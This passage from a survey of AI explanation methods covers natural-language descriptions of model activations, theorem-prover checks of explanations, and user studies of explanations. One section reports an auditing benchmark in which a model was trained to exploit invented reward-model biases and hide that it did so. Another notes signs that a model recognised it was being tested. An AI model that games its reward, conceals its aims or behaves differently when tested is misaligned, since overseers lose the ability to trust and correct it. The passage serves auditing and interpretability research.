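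The most practical success was helping to trace a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the user's message reached the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The same pattern appeared in transcripts for five languages, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

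### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

In the auditing benchmark, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it did so. The auditor, an AI agent, succeeds if it discovers that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit such biases.

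Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model. When auditors could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the NLA didn't help, because a search found them almost at once.

Two conditions favoured success. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. NLAs from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained traces of the documents. When a description named the invented study, the name may have come partly from those weights rather than from the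 activation. This makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate, though the clue may still be useful to an auditor.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain a lot that isn't in the input. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the input. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for other companies' models. One language model answered questions using only the descriptions, and also picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. Another checked every claim against the input.

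| Model | Questions right | Continuation right | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column overstates the errors somewhat. A correct claim about what the model was about to write, such as "rabbit", could count as unsupported because the input doesn't contain it. Still, many claims are plainly false. For a text about a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

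That example also suggests how a false claim can earn a reward. A sentence about somebody's real name moves the reconstruction towards activations for texts about real names, even if it gives the wrong name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring words were right more often than those that didn't. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to check a single claim.

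More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat, and when Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced the warm-start summaries with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This is strong evidence against treating a high FVE as a sign that a description is true.

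Lek and colleagues also showed that the loss can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description narrows this down to east or west. The smallest achievable average loss is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. East and west cancel out, so μ is zero and the loss is 2, the same as without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise, which is easier when the description narrows the direction to east or west. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

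A more direct remedy is to reward accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final round of training in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward can't be applied to claims about the aims or plans of the model being explained, because nobody can check those against the text.

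### Whether the text adds anything to the input

A verbaliser might infer roughly what the input was from the activations and then comment on it, as any reader could. The 2025 paper *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* compared several verbalisation methods with a language model that received only the input text, and found that the text-only model did as well or better on tests of extracting facts.

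Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tried to rule this out with models that had learned facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. The input contained only a person's name, so the facts had to come from the model. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

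Arithmetic on activations provides better evidence. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". For combinations like this, the description named the expected word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time at the best position, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. No input produces such an activation, so the verbaliser can't have been repeating an input. They also subtracted an original model's activations from those of its Taboo version on the same input, and the descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

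A weak model sometimes can't use information that is in its input. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and a writer's native language. Under almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. Someone with access to a strong model may therefore gain little from such descriptions.

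### Identifying a state without explaining an output

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to judging a description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. They imagine a description that lists words the state responds to, such as "sorry", and then gives the state's purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the list of words alone. The purpose is the explanation, but it improves the score only if its wording brings the reconstruction closer to the target, so a false account of the purpose could score just as well.

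Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that if a verbaliser always swapped "rewarded" and "penalised" and the reconstructor reversed the swap, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would learn the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï also asked a language model to pick the true account of a conversation from closely matched false ones, using either NLA descriptions or the transcript as evidence. On a scale where 0% means the evidence didn't help and 100% means a perfect ranking, NLA descriptions scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another, while the transcript scored 92% to 100%.

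In the steering results, changing "reward" to "penalty" did change what the model wrote, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. This reading is fair, because strong enough steering towards "mouse" could make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned to write "rabbit". A better test of the plan would be to delete "rabbit" from the description without replacing it with another animal, and see whether the model still wrote "rabbit".

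Results also differed when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. Opus 4.6 behaved as before, but Haiku 3.5 consistently switched to "mouse" when they used an NLA from the layer where earlier research had located the planning. This is good evidence that the state at the line break controls the rhyme in Haiku. The evidence comes from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score, which would have been the same had they not intervened.

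Descriptions also rarely connect a cause to its effect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary prompts and tested which edits changed it. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the two parameters a and b. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles or NLAs than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The activations may sometimes contain the missing information. In Denamganaï's experiments, a simple classifier could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused an answer,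 yet the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Šekrst and Geld's objection seems right about the reconstruction score, but descriptions are still useful as a source of hypotheses. In the Russian case, a description showed researchers where to look, and they found the reason in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs in this way. Some hypotheses, however, have no such independent check. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that the model recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the model suspected a test, but also if its activations merely reflected artificial wording.

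Šekrst and Geld propose editing each claim about a state's purpose and running the edited version through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. This method would identify claims that contribute nothing, but it couldn't distinguish "the model believes this is a test" from "the prompt looks artificial" unless researchers found a case where the two would lead to different behaviour.

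## Checking written explanations with formal logic

A written explanation is usually also an argument that the answer is right, and formal logic can check that argument once someone has translated its sentences into formulas. Language models can now do this translation, so researchers have combined them with theorem provers, programs that search for formal proofs, to test whether an answer follows from its explanation.

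### A proof for the guitar pair

The guitar example becomes three formulas, in which m, g and p stand for the man, the guitar and the event of playing. "Agent" marks who does something, "Patient" marks what they do it to, and ∃ means "there is".

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Premise: A man plays guitar on stage. | Man(m) ∧ Guitar(g) ∧ Playing(p) ∧ Agent(p, m) ∧ Patient(p, g) ∧ OnStage(p) |
| Explanation: Playing guitar is performing music. | ∀e ∀y (Playing(e) ∧ Patient(e, y) ∧ Guitar(y) → PerformingMusic(e)) |
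| Hypothesis: A man is performing music. | ∃x ∃e (Man(x) ∧ PerformingMusic(e) ∧ Agent(e, x)) |

The proof takes three steps:

1. The premise gives Playing(p), Patient(p, g) and Guitar(g).
2. The explanation holds for every event and object, so it holds for p and g, which gives PerformingMusic(p).
3. The premise also gives Man(m) and Agent(p, m), so there is a man who is performing music.

Without the explanation, step 2 fails. The premise doesn't mention performing music, so we can describe a situation in which the man plays his guitar and no event counts as performing music. This is absurd, but the prover can't rule it out because it uses only the formulas. The premise is true in this situation and the hypothesis is false, so the hypothesis can't be proved from the premise.

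### Repairing an explanation until the proof works

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, built a system called Explanation-Refiner that runs this check and repairs explanations that fail it:

1. A language model translates each sentence of the explanation into an axiom, and the premise and hypothesis into a theorem to prove.
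2. Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, reports syntax errors such as missing brackets, and the model corrects them.
3. The model outlines an argument in words and turns it into formal proof steps, which Isabelle checks.
4. If a step fails, the model receives the error and the sentences involved, and rewrites the explanation.
5. The process repeats up to ten times.

Proofs often fail because an explanation leaves out something obvious. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the premise describes a man and a woman on a park bench and the hypothesis is "People outside". The explanation, that a man and woman are at the park, would satisfy most readers, but the prover couldn't finish the proof because no sentence stated that men and women are people or that parks are outside.

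That paper's improved system, Faithful-Refiner, analyses each sentence's grammar before translating it and checks words such as "all" and "some" against common knowledge. It also looks for contradictions, because anything follows from contradictory axioms. If an explanation implied that a guitar both is and is not an instrument, the prover could use that contradiction to prove that the man is asleep. The system therefore has the prover try to derive "false" from the axioms, and corrects them if the prover succeeds.

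The table shows the share of explanations that passed before and after repair, based on 100 explanations per dataset. Each e-SNLI explanation is one sentence long. QASC and WorldTree contain school science questions. Explanations have about two sentences in QASC and up to 16 in WorldTree.

| System and model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
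| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

The pass rates measure the translation into logic as much as the explanation, so the low starting figures don't mean that people wrote the original explanations badly. In the 2025 experiments, between 13% and 41% of the e-SNLI explanations passed at first, depending on the system and the model that translated them. In the 2024 experiments, using GPT-4 as the translator for Llama 2 70B raised the final share that passed on e-SNLI from 7% to 65%.

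A valid repaired explanation can still be poor. About 2% of GPT-4's repaired explanations for QASC contained a false sentence, such as "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is wrong about snakes. A few explanations, mostly for WorldTree, only restated the premise and hypothesis. A sentence like "If a man plays guitar on stage, a man is performing music" would always pass the logical check without explaining why the hypothesis follows from the premise.

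### Checking a chain of thought

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's reasoning one step at a time. In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the model writes that he is at most 18 in 2023. A logic solver can't derive this from the birth year alone, so a language model proposes the missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes. The user gets a list of all such premises and can decide whether to accept them.

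A step fails if it contradicts what came before, or if the system can't translate it or find premises that support it. Strictly speaking, the solver would classify the claim "Charlie is at most 15" as unsupported, because the premises only set an upper limit of 18, although Feng and colleagues write that it would count as a contradiction.

The tests used logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). If the reasoning failed the logic check, the model received the errors and tried again.

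| Questions | Reasoning passed | Correct, if passed | Correct, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| Biomedical | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
| Tax law | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Passing the check is good evidence of a correct answer on the logic puzzles but only weak evidence on the biomedical questions. Before the second attempt, about 80% of the biomedical answers whose reasoning failed the check were correct, nearly as high a share as among those that passed. The second attempt made more of the reasoning provable but barely changed how many answers were correct.

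Newer systems treat failures more cautiously. *Prove What You Can* (2026) translates and checks each step separately and never counts an unproved step against the model. The share of steps it can prove still helps predict which answers are reliable. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks each step by refutation before the model writes the next one. It adds the negation of the conclusion and looks for a contradiction. For the guitar pair, the solver would add "no man is performing music" to the premise and explanation, and find that they can't all be true.

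Another option is to avoid formulas. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) presents 1,840 trees in which people combined simple facts, step by step, into an answer. Each step only has to be something that "a person would typically infer", so the park bench explanation would probably pass. *Entailer* (2022) describes a model that generates such steps and then scores its confidence in each premise and inference. Avoiding formulas prevents translation errors, but the check is only as reliable as the model's own scores.

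### Letting a solver compute the answer

All the systems so far use the prover to check an existing answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a solver, an ordinary program such as a Python interpreter, to produce the answer. A language model splits the question into smaller ones, written in words, and writes code for each. The solver then runs the code.

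One question is about a woman called Gabrielle, her daughter Dorothy and Dorothy's son Vincent. The model writes the two family relationships as code. The solver then applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson, and outputs "grandson". For the guitar pair, the model would write the three formulas, and the prover would determine whether the answer is "entailment".

Lyu and colleagues tested this with Codex, a model that OpenAI withdrew in 2023. The method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks, with accuracy rising from 63.3% to 72.3% on school mathematics and from 48.5% to 58.9% on family relationships. When the model had to work out the result of its code itself, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 50.8 points. Models have improved a lot since then, so these gains may no longer hold.

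The exception was StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. Accuracy there fell from 72.5% to 63.0%. Syntax errors accounted for 29% of the cases in which only ordinary chain of thought was right. StrategyQA's questions also depend more on knowing facts than on calculating with them, so a solver helps less.

A correct answer can come from wrong reasoning. The model correctly answered "true" when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Crowdworkers judged the reasoning fully correct for two-thirds of the correct StrategyQA answers, compared with over 90% of the correct mathematics answers.

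*Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same idea to logic problems, and guarantees sound reasoning only if the model has translated the problem correctly. A wrong translation can still run, so *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) measures separately how many translated programs run and how many of those give the right answer. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the logic when a strict translation doesn't lead to a single answer. This could allow it to answer more questions, but those answers no longer follow strictly from the formulas.

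### Choosing the most consistent statements

A model's statements can also contradict one another. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, found that GPT-3 accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero". Their method generates many explanations, including bad ones, and lets a solver sort them out:

1. The model explains why a statement would be true, and also why it would be false.
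2. It then judges each explanation and its negation. If it accepts one and rejects the other, the explanation can stay.
3. Otherwise the model explains the explanation in the same way. The program deletes any branch that never reaches a statement the model judges consistently.
4. The program gives each remaining statement and each logical link between statements a weight.
5. A solver finds the combination of true and false that satisfies the greatest total weight.

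The weight of a statement E is

(p(true | E) − p(true | ¬E)) / (p(true | E) + p(true | ¬E)),

where p(true | E) is the probability that the model judges E to be true. If the model gives E a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.05, the weight is 0.9. The weight of a link depends on how much more readily the model writes E as a reason for one answer than for the opposite answer. In the main experiments, a small entailment model identified the links instead, and each had a weight of 1.

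Take the statement "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", which Jung and colleagues use as an example. Suppose the model explains "false" with "Kirk is a character in Star Trek" (weight 0.9, link 0.9) and "true" with "Kirk commands a spaceship" (weight 0.8, link 0.6). These are the best combinations, with invented weights:

| Part of Star Wars | In Star Trek | Commands a spaceship | Weight satisfied |
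|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | true | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6 |
| false | true | false | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.4 |
| true | true | true | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 |
| true | false | true | 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.3 |

The solver picks the top row, accepting both facts about Kirk and dropping the link from commanding a spaceship to being in Star Wars.

With GPT-3, this method reached 69.5% accuracy on common-sense statements from the CSQA 2.0 benchmark, compared with 60.8% for the best other prompting method. On CREAK, which also tests factual knowledge, it reached 85.2%, compared with 75.4%. But a consistent set of statements can still support a wrong answer. Experts examined 50 wrong answers, and in 42% of them every statement the solver had accepted was factually correct. Jung and colleagues suggest that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer.

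### Translation errors that the prover accepts

Some translation errors are easy to catch because they make a proof fail, and these are less dangerous than errors that make a proof succeed. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. The solver treats the two as unrelated, so a proof that depends on their connection fails.

Quan and colleagues (2025) counted errors by hand in samples of 100 translated problems. For DeepSeek-V3, the prover could detect errors in variables (27% on e-SNLI and 44% on WorldTree), but not wrong quantifiers (10% and 31%) or wrong implications (3% and 23%). The paper's table labels these results Explanation-Refiner but also uses them as the baseline for tests that remove parts of Faithful-Refiner, so it isn't clear which system they describe.

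A translator can also correct a mistake in an explanation before the prover checks it. If a model explained the guitar pair with "owning a guitar is performing music", and the translator wrote the formula for playing a guitar instead, the proof would succeed and the bad explanation would pass.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions, had a language model make a small change to each that should make it wrong, and gave both versions to eight translators. A good translation should be provable if the step is correct and refutable if it is wrong. In one case, the model changed a 45 to a 51. The translator treated x as a whole number, although the step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, which no whole number satisfies. The prover could derive the wrong result from this impossible assumption.

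All four specialised translators often turned wrong steps into provable statements. Goedel, which did best on correct steps, also corrected the most errors on the three harder datasets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made such corrections less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect the cause is the specialised translators' training, which rewards provable statements. Their test gives only a lower bound on the error rate, because a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

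Repeatedly revising a formula until it is accepted can move it further from the original meaning. *LeanSide* (2026) reports an expert review of a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the translation, and the system kept revising it until the slip was gone, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. The repair loops for written explanations carry a similar risk because they also continue until a proof succeeds.

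*Beyond Compilation* (2026) reviews 145 rejected translations into Lean and classifies 132 of them as real translation errors, including statements that are true whatever the original sentence meant. A computer-checked proof is therefore reliable evidence about the formula, but someone still has to check that the formula matches the sentence.

### Valid but not the model's reason

Even with a perfect translation, a proof does not show why a network gave its answer. The proof for the guitar pair depends only on the three sentences, so it holds even if the network just checked the hypothesis for words that signal a contradiction.

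The experiments with the two repair systems can't test faithfulness, because people wrote the original explanations to justify labels they already knew. Using the same loop on a model's own explanations could make them less faithful. An explanation might accurately describe a bad inference that led to the model's answer. The proof would then fail, and the loop would replace the explanation with a better argument that had played no part in the answer.

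A failed proof doesn't establish that an explanation is unfaithful, because models make bad inferences and an invalid explanation may describe the reasoning that led to the answer. It does give a reader grounds for suspicion. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes fluent reasoning by GPT-3.5 in which two steps introduced unsupported information, another contradicted the premises, and the reasoning as a whole didn't support the conclusion. When an answer that follows such reasoning is correct, it may be correct by coincidence or for a reason that the text leaves out.

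The case for faithfulness is much stronger when a solver computes the answer. The code about Vincent and Dorothy produced "grandson", and different code could have produced a different answer. The claim about Pakistan was also part of the reasoning that led to "true", so reporting it is faithful even though the claim is false.

This guarantee covers only the code. Lyu and colleagues mix the code with natural-language comments, which are easier to read but don't run. Removing all the comments hardly changed accuracy on three of the four datasets they tested. Nothing in their main experiments forced the comments to match the code, so a user who reads only the comments could misunderstand the calculation.

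The guarantee also doesn't cover why the model wrote that code, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage remains opaque. If a user hints that the answer is 5, a model could write a program that returns 5. The program would faithfully explain the calculation but would not show that the hint influenced the translation. DeepProbLog has the same limitation, since the rule explains "stop" but not why the network reported a red light.

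In maieutic prompting, the accepted statements help to determine the answer, but so do the weights and the rejected statements. A user who sees only "Kirk is a character in Star Trek" sees part of what caused the answer, but not the probabilities that gave this statement more weight than the alternatives.

### From formulas back to words

Few people want to read formulas, so some systems also translate in the other direction. For example, a language model could put the ambulance's rule into words:

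- Formula: stop ↔ pedestrian ∨ (red light ∧ ¬emergency)
- Sentence: "It stops for pedestrians and red lights, except in an emergency."

The sentence sounds right, but the siren exception could also apply to pedestrians. A reader who took it that way would expect an ambulance with its siren on to keep driving when a person is on the crossing, but the formula requires it to stop. A sentence can also fail to distinguish "if" from "exactly when".

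*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a way to catch such losses. A language model turns a sentence into a formula, the formula back into a sentence, and that sentence into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. For the ambulance, the second formula might be stop ↔ (pedestrian ∨ red light) ∧ ¬emergency, and the solver would find that the formulas differ when the siren is on and a pedestrian is present. A separate entailment model measured 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning in rules that failed this check as in rules that passed. The check can miss a condition that the first translation dropped, because both formulas would then lack it. It can also miss an ambiguity if the model happens to resolve it correctly when writing the second formula but a human reader doesn't.

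Comparing sentences is less exact, because a similarity score can stay high when a sentence loses a small word such as "not". Quan and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules to turn formulas back into sentences, then measured how similar these were to the originals, with 1 a perfect match. Faithful-Refiner averaged 0.79 on e-SNLI and 0.60 on WorldTree, compared with 0.67 and 0.42 for Explanation-Refiner. Quan and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures how closely the translation matches the original sentence, not whether the explanation gives the reasons for a network's output.

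The names in a formula need translating too. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates engineering requirements into temporal logic and back. Temporal logic formulas describe how things must behave over time. The system's sentence generator receives a definition of each basic statement along with the formula. The definitions help it choose the right words, but if the network value named "red light" also responds to pedestrians, a sentence about red lights will repeat the naming error.

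Sufficient reasons lose even more of their meaning in ordinary language. When the car faces both a pedestrian and a red light, the natural explanation is "The car stopped because of the pedestrian". Most people would wrongly infer that the car would have driven on if the pedestrian hadn't been there. A safer version is "The pedestrian alone was enough to make the car stop, and there may be other sufficient reasons".

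The sentence also has to state the range the proof covers, and a language model may well remove that condition when it shortens the sentence to make it easier to read.

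## What people gain from formulas and sentences

An explanation can be faithful, or even come with a proof, and still not help the person who receives it. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether it helps. Researchers have run many such experiments on sentences but few on formulas, and the results for both are less encouraging than is assumed in many papers on explanation methods.

### Whether people can read a formula

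Barbiero and colleagues set the longest formula that laypeople can handle at about nine terms. They took this limit from research on short-term memory rather than from a test with readers. They cite a 1956 paper with "seven, plus or minus two" in its title and a 2001 paper with "the magical number 4" in its title. Nine is the top of the first range and more than twice the second figure. Reading a formula is also a different skill from remembering separate items, because a reader with the formula on the page doesn't have to remember it but does have to work out what its "not"s and "or"s mean together.

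In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can use formulas to check a robot's plans. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, which can require that something happen within ten steps or never happen. Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case gave a starting position and a formula for the blue team's plans, and participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win.

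Suppose the formula requires blue to reach the flag within ten steps and return home within twenty. If it allows a route through a square occupied by a red player, some permitted plans lose, so the formula is invalid. Participants could also answer that the formula was valid, or that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed blue to lose, which are the ones a safety engineer most needs to catch. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there, when the task required them to look for a losing one.

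The researchers presented the formulas as raw symbols, as indented English text, and as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Formula length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference either, though errors rose slightly with length. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

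These formulas are harder than red light ∨ pedestrian, which doesn't involve time, so people may still be able to read a rule with two concepts in it. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues describe, students on a course in formal specification got 89% of questions right when they had to recognise symbols, 79% for logical implications and 63% for incomplete operations. Short formulas over named concepts are probably closer to the easier questions. But to check a driving network's formula, people have to work out whether it ever allows something dangerous, as they did in the game, and knowing the symbols isn't enough for that.

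Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. Of the 25 that made such a claim about people, none had tested it on anyone except the authors. To make formulas easier to use, Siu and colleagues suggest, among other things, showing example plans next to the formula and asking people to choose the valid formula from several, which would avoid the tendency to answer "valid".

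### Advice on used cars

Persuasion is a bigger problem than readability for natural-language explanations. People need to accept a model's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. If an explanation only makes them agree more often, they will accept more good advice but also more bad advice.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in a preregistered experiment with 240 people, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Each participant saw photographs and specifications of 16 used cars and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 also gave a verdict on each car. Three car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the model was right about exactly 75% of them. Some participants also received a short written explanation of the verdict, and some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs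 alone and the specifications alone.

| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts, each explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Averaged over both kinds of display, explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The share of correct decisions rose by about three percentage points. This gain is uncertain because it was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, although it passed the planned one-sided test.

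More importantly, the gain doesn't mean that people got better at telling good advice from bad. The model was usually right, so agreeing with it more often was bound to raise their accuracy. If it had been right only half the time, the same two changes would have raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Every group was also less accurate than the 75% it would have reached by accepting all the advice. When people overrode the model, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right.

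Separate verdicts were more clearly harmful. They made people less likely to override wrong advice, reducing the rate from 41.9% to 35.8%. They affected decisions only when they agreed with each other, and people seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation. The researchers had arranged the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Relying on agreement wasn't foolish, since agreement between two sources is often informative outside the experiment, and nothing on the screen could have told participants that it was uninformative here.

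Other research has produced similar findings. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. They cite another, covering 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model whether or not it was right. It recommends measuring directly whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Simulatability does not measure this, because an observer could predict every answer a model gives without knowing which are correct.

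### Checking the evidence

According to a common view, which *Justified or Just Convincing?* attributes to Fok and Weld, explanations rarely help because they don't let people verify the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 participants a way to verify a language model's answers. Each participant looked at eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with the model's verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

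One group received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of the model's uncertainty generated with the CLUE method, and a third received text that only restated the verdict and the percentage. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
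| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People in all three groups were much more likely to use correct verdicts than wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to over-reliance when the evidence is available. That is plausible, but they chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects. People who read explanations of the verdict used wrong verdicts four points more often than those with no explanation, and a real effect of that size could fail to reach significance.

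Overall, participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. The second figure includes the group given an uninformative explanation. In the two groups given real explanations, it was about 60%, and people who read explanations of uncertainty reported using them about as often as the documents. These figures reflect what people found useful, which isn't quite the same as what they considered reliable. Some participants said they couldn't fully trust the documents because the researchers had left out the sources, and some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

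The last column of the table is more worrying, because it shows that far fewer people opened all the evidence when they had an explanation to read. This saves time when the explanation is good, and Warren and colleagues suggest that one document or the explanation alone was often enough. But people who skip the evidence also skip the check that would have exposed a bad explanation. People who trusted the system more also tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less, although these correlations were weak.

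Explanations helped some people find mistakes. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." The explanations in this study quoted or summarised parts of the documents, so readers could compare the two. Readers could also open the documents with one click in the same window. In an earlier experiment that offered links to outside sources, people clicked at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time.

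The car buyers also had the photographs and specifications, but these don't determine what a car is worth. Someone who reads that a price is fair for the mileage needs to know the market to disagree. The difference between the two experiments fits Fok and Weld's diagnosis, but it isn't strong evidence because the tasks differ in many other ways.

### Explanations as arguments

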